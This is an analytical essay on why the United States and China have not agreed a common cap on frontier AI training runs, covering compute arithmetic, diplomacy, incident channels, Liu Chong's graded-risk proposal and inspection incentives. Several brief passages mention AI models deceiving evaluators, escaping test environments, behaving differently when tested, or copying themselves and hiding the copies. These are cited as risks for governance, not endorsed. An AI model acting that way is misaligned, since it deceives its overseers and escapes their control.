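Suppose the largest American training run has used 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest Chinese run 2 × 10²⁶, and that both figures double every year. If a treaty held each country to its present level, China's largest run would remain a quarter the size of the American one while the treaty lasted. Under a common ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, American developers would reach the limit in about four months and Chinese developers in a little over two years, after which the largest runs in both countries would be the same size.

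A common ceiling favours whichever country is behind. The side with more chips could still do more training runs at the ceiling and serve more customers, and chip controls might stop Chinese developers from reaching it on time. Still, a government worried mainly about being behind ought to find such a ceiling fairly attractive, but China has never proposed one.

Bresnick's partial explanation is that Beijing is optimistic about managing AI's near-term risks. It may not think it needs a cap. Economic growth also matters a great deal to Beijing. KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026) mentions hundreds of billions in state-led funds for AI and a government aim for the technology to reach 90 percent of key industrial sectors by 2030. A cap at the frontier wouldn't necessarily prevent that, since factories can do a great deal with existing models, but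 officials with targets to meet may not want to take the risk.

Another possible explanation is that Beijing expects to catch up without a treaty. Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind the best American ones on benchmark scores in October 2026, compared with 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But benchmarks are a poor guide to who could build superintelligence first, and China's share of computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is about a fifth of the American share. If the gap closed on both measures and Beijing still avoided discussing a cap, fear of coming second would be a much less believable explanation.

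### Cheap talk

Outside observers have read the Action Plan and the new organisation in Shanghai as bids for influence among developing countries. Seeking that influence is also the best explanation for China's record on international texts. China has supported nearly every broad statement about AI, asked for a bigger role for the UN, and stayed vague whenever a text or a journalist's question touched on limits on its own developers.

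Chinese commentators discuss influence quite openly. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* calls for the two countries to move past zero-sum thinking. Because its examples of successful cooperation are largely commercial, such as a joint "AI cloud super factory" by Lenovo and Nvidia, the article amounts to an argument for more AI and fewer barriers to selling it.

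If a May 2026 account by the Carnegie Endowment is broadly right, Beijing treated the only formal safety talks under Biden as a chance to pursue a more immediate aim, getting chips. Carnegie says the Americans took technical experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. This account slightly overstates the contrast, because China's delegation also included officials from its science and industry ministries.

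The cheap-talk explanation doesn't account for the guidance China writes for its own developers. The technology analyst Poe Zhao writes in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and calls for developers to validate safety during training. China doesn't need a standards committee's list of risks to impress Kenya or Indonesia, so the concern is probably real, though the diplomacy is probably also a bid for influence.

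### Trump, or the American lead?

The simplest explanation for the American refusals is that they reflect one administration's policy. This fits the record on the texts: Biden's diplomats accepted the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul and led the first UN resolution on AI, while Trump's refused to sign in Paris and voted against the scientific panel. A future president could very likely return to such texts.

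The explanation mostly fails for a cap, because Biden didn't propose one either. He also began the chip controls. Carnegie argues that Washington should reject any trade of "chips for safety", meaning looser export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments, "just as it was rejected in 2024". If that trade was rejected in 2024, Biden's officials turned down the bargain most likely to interest Beijing.

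The Trump administration also does not have a single view. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said in its *Media Briefing* (2026) that she was a little surprised when Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated their hard line at the UN in September after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been more open about AI safety. In November, CNA reported that Bessent said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and doesn't know whom it can talk to. She thought AI safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, and that Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after losing Congress.

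The American lead in AI is the stronger explanation for the US position. It explains why that position changed little between Biden and Trump, despite their many other disagreements, and why both preferred limits that apply to China. By the arithmetic above, a cap on both countries would also eliminate the US advantage.

Yet the leading country should favor a freeze, which would keep it ahead for good, and Trump has shown no interest in that either. Part of the reason must be his belief that the predicted disasters won't happen. Someone who believes that would see nothing to gain from stopping, even while ahead. The lead also poorly explains the timing of his remarks, which changed direction while the benchmark gap kept shrinking. He said in May 2026 that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", as China-US Focus quoted him. In September he called the push for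 a slowdown a conspiracy, and by November he was again talking about joint guardrails.

### Only international bodies?

Kratsios told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Two days later the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel with China. This suggests that the administration objects to who makes the rules, and is willing to deal directly with Beijing on some issues.

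The distinction holds up fairly well for warnings about accidents and for the use of AI in war, the subjects on which Trump's officials have reported progress with China. It has never been tested on development. When Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", he added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (KIOS). The Department of Justice enforces American law after someone has broken it, so he doesn't seem to have meant a limit agreed with Xi. Kratsios's argument against a pause wasn't confined to the UN either.

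### How much the relationship could bear

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations puts less weight on either government's preferences than on the relationship between them. He thinks the September result may be close to the most that relationship allows. If so, even a president who wanted a cap would struggle to get one as long as the United States is ahead and China is close enough to hope to catch up.

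So far his explanation appears right. In November the presidents added an understanding on military AI that only the American side has described, and no formal session of the dialogue has been reported. But two months is a short time to judge by, and these events would fit his explanation even if either government had privately decided against limits.

The two countries see some of the same dangers. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate documents in their original languages, and found strong overlap on some points and moderate overlap on others, in both the risks described and the ways of governing them. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that the major powers are starting to agree on catastrophic risk in particular. In *Ahead of Beijing*,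 the American specialists Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), who had returned from China shortly before the May summit, call for collaboration on loss of control. But agreeing that a danger exists doesn't commit either government to a limit. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, describes the risks as shared but concedes that no major power wants to fall behind. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, notes that experts have identified shared risks at one conference after another, and doubts that a single comprehensive agreement is the way to address them.

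Others expect the small agreements to grow. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful even when relations get worse. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested at an October event that the two governments begin with "selective sharing" instead of negotiating detailed rules on what each must disclose. They could start with incidents already in the news and add to that "as we go along" (China Daily).

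The channel might eventually lead to discussion of limits. Officials who discuss the Hugging Face break-in need to agree on what happened, then on what would count as a similar case, and after a few cases they have a working definition of a serious incident. If an incident happened during training, someone would eventually ask whether the developer should have stopped. Neither Triolo nor Chan claims that the channel would lead to a cap, and there is no particular reason to expect it to. The American–Soviet hotline, for example, lasted for decades alongside an arms race.

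At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called for technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, including in models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He thought these exchanges could improve safety without binding restraints on either side. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials say the talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect gives Beijing as much reason to send delegates who know little as it gives Washington to attend.

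Bresnick doubts that the channel will be much use, because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating in a crisis. He also thinks neither side wants to slow down, and that binding mutual rules are not an option for now. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he said. He thought the two sides perceived the risks too differently and lacked the data they would need, and that standards and guidelines were more realistic.

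In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged the two governments to discuss the pace of frontier AI development anyway, starting with how to define urgent safety concerns. A similar idea had support in Beijing.

### Liu Chong's proposal

Shortly after the September summit, Liu Chong proposed that the two countries develop a common language for AI risk. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. The South Korean news agency Newspim (2026) reported the proposal, crediting the South China Morning Post.

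Liu thinks AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. Instead of fixing abstract red lines, he wants a system in which the response gets stronger as the risk grows. Governments, companies and researchers would need shared answers to questions such as these:

- How much can an AI system do by itself before its autonomy counts as dangerous?
- Which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident?
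- As the risk rises, at what point should developers slow training or stop it?

The last question goes beyond anything either government has put on the dialogue's agenda, because it concerns development, before a model reaches any user. Liu doesn't say what the answer should be, who would decide that the point had come, or what would happen to a developer that carried on.

If the two countries had agreed to a red line against models copying themselves to outside computers, a developer whose model did so in a test would clearly have crossed it. Under his graded approach, officials might instead ask for more tests after one copy, slower training after several, and a halt if the model also tried to hide the copies. Grading is more sensible in some ways, since a rule written for this year's models may be pointless or absurd in two years. But it gives the two sides something to argue about at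 every step, and there would be no fixed limit for a government to breach.

Liu also says neither country would have to share model parameters or core technology, or adopt the other's industrial policy. He says the arrangement should survive even if competition gets worse. But he wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, because most of their best models are closed. That would suit China, whose leading developers publish many of their models.

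#### What his affiliation is worth

Liu's job at CICIR makes the proposal more interesting than an ordinary academic's, but also easier to overrate. CICIR studies foreign policy for the Chinese leadership, so officials can be expected to know about ideas its researchers publish and probably don't mind foreigners hearing them. The proposal might be a deliberate test of the American reaction, or it might equally be one specialist's opinion.

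Experts in China affect policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the scholars and technologists whose arguments inspire and frame policy before officials write it. That process can take years, and most proposals presumably never become policy.

CICIR doesn't seem to have a settled position, either. Li Yan, who heads its institute for technology and cybersecurity, wrote in *中美AI博弈*, published by the Hong Kong site HK01, that healthy competition needs a multilateral framework to cap its intensity or draw red lines. So she is open to the red lines that Liu would rather avoid. Her word for "cap", *fengding*, refers to the intensity of the competition, so quoting her as supporting a cap on AI capability would be a mistake.

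Other specialists have also asked for terms to be defined before rules are written. Sun Bingyan of the University of International Relations in Beijing, in *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026), wanted the two sides to decide which problems are safety risks, which belong to the regulation of research, and which incidents they should report to each other. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, thought the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

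Researchers from Tsinghua and Brookings have already done some of the work on vocabulary. They have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terms, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a Tsinghua report. This shows that Liu's proposal is feasible, but neither government has adopted a cap in those seven years.

### Would inspections change the answer?

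A simpler explanation, which all of these leave out, is that neither government would sign a cap it couldn't check. Whether better inspections would help depends on what each government wants.

Suppose a government rates a world in which both countries stop at 10, and a race at 4. The worst case, in which it stops while the other secretly continues, gets −20. If p is the chance that the other side complies, signing is worth more than racing when:

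10p − 20(1 − p) > 4

That requires p to be above 80 percent, which is a lot of trust to place in a rival. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to raise the worst case from −20 to 0, p would only need to be above 40 percent. But a government that rates both countries stopping at only 3, below the 4 it gives to a race, shouldn't sign at any value of p, even with perfect inspections.

Trump's public remarks put him closer to the last case, since he has said that the feared disasters won't happen and that whoever wins AI wins. Xi is harder to place because he speaks of both keeping AI under human control and developing it quickly. Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, noted that opinions on AI range from a normal technology that takes decades to spread to a superintelligence explosion within a few years. Officials at opposite ends of that range would rate a race very differently,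 even within one government.

#### What officials have said about inspectors

Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would let the other's inspectors into its AI laboratories or data centres. The closest American statements are mixed, and none is about Chinese officials inspecting an American company. Trump offered to lead work on an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, and his administration wants chips that reveal which country they are in, but Kratsios has rejected any international oversight of AI.

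Chinese law gives the state some access to its own developers. Zhao explains in The Indian Express that regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind a public service, but that no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model. We can't infer from this how Beijing would respond to a request for foreign access, but admitting foreign evaluators would be a bigger change for a government that hasn't yet let in independent domestic ones.

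Both countries have accepted inspections of private industry before. They joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in each country, although American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. This precedent weakens any claim that either government rejects inspectors on principle. It is a less useful guide to their positions on AI, because neither country thought chemical weapons would decide which of them led the world.

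AI inspectors would also see things that each side wants to hide. American companies would worry about the theft of model parameters and training methods. A count of the chips in China's data centres might reveal how many had arrived despite the export controls. Inspectors could avoid some of this exposure by checking only power use and chip records, but they would miss more violations.

#### What a refusal can't show

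Neither government has refused a text that offered a verified cap on equal terms. The United States turned down a statement of aims in Paris and a panel of scientists at the UN. China declined to endorse a voluntary text on military AI in Seoul, and attacked a slowdown designed to keep it behind. On this argument, neither the texts they refused nor the texts they signed show whether either government would accept such a cap.

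The argument is correct but incomplete, because both governments have also written their own documents, in which they could ask for whatever they liked. The American AI Action Plan calls for dominance, while China's three plans call for more data centres, open-source software and a larger role for the UN.

China's omission is the more surprising, because it often proposes arms control that it can expect the United States to refuse. In 2008 it joined Russia in proposing a treaty against weapons in outer space, with no verification system, and the United States objected. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control and now China's ambassador to the UN, said China would gladly join nuclear talks if the Americans first cut their arsenal to China's level. China's arsenal was then about a twentieth the size of the American one, and Fu acknowledged that such a cut wasn't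 going to happen. China has made no similar offer on AI, such as a common ceiling once the United States lifts its chip controls. That suggests that Chinese leaders either don't want a ceiling or worry that the United States might accept one.
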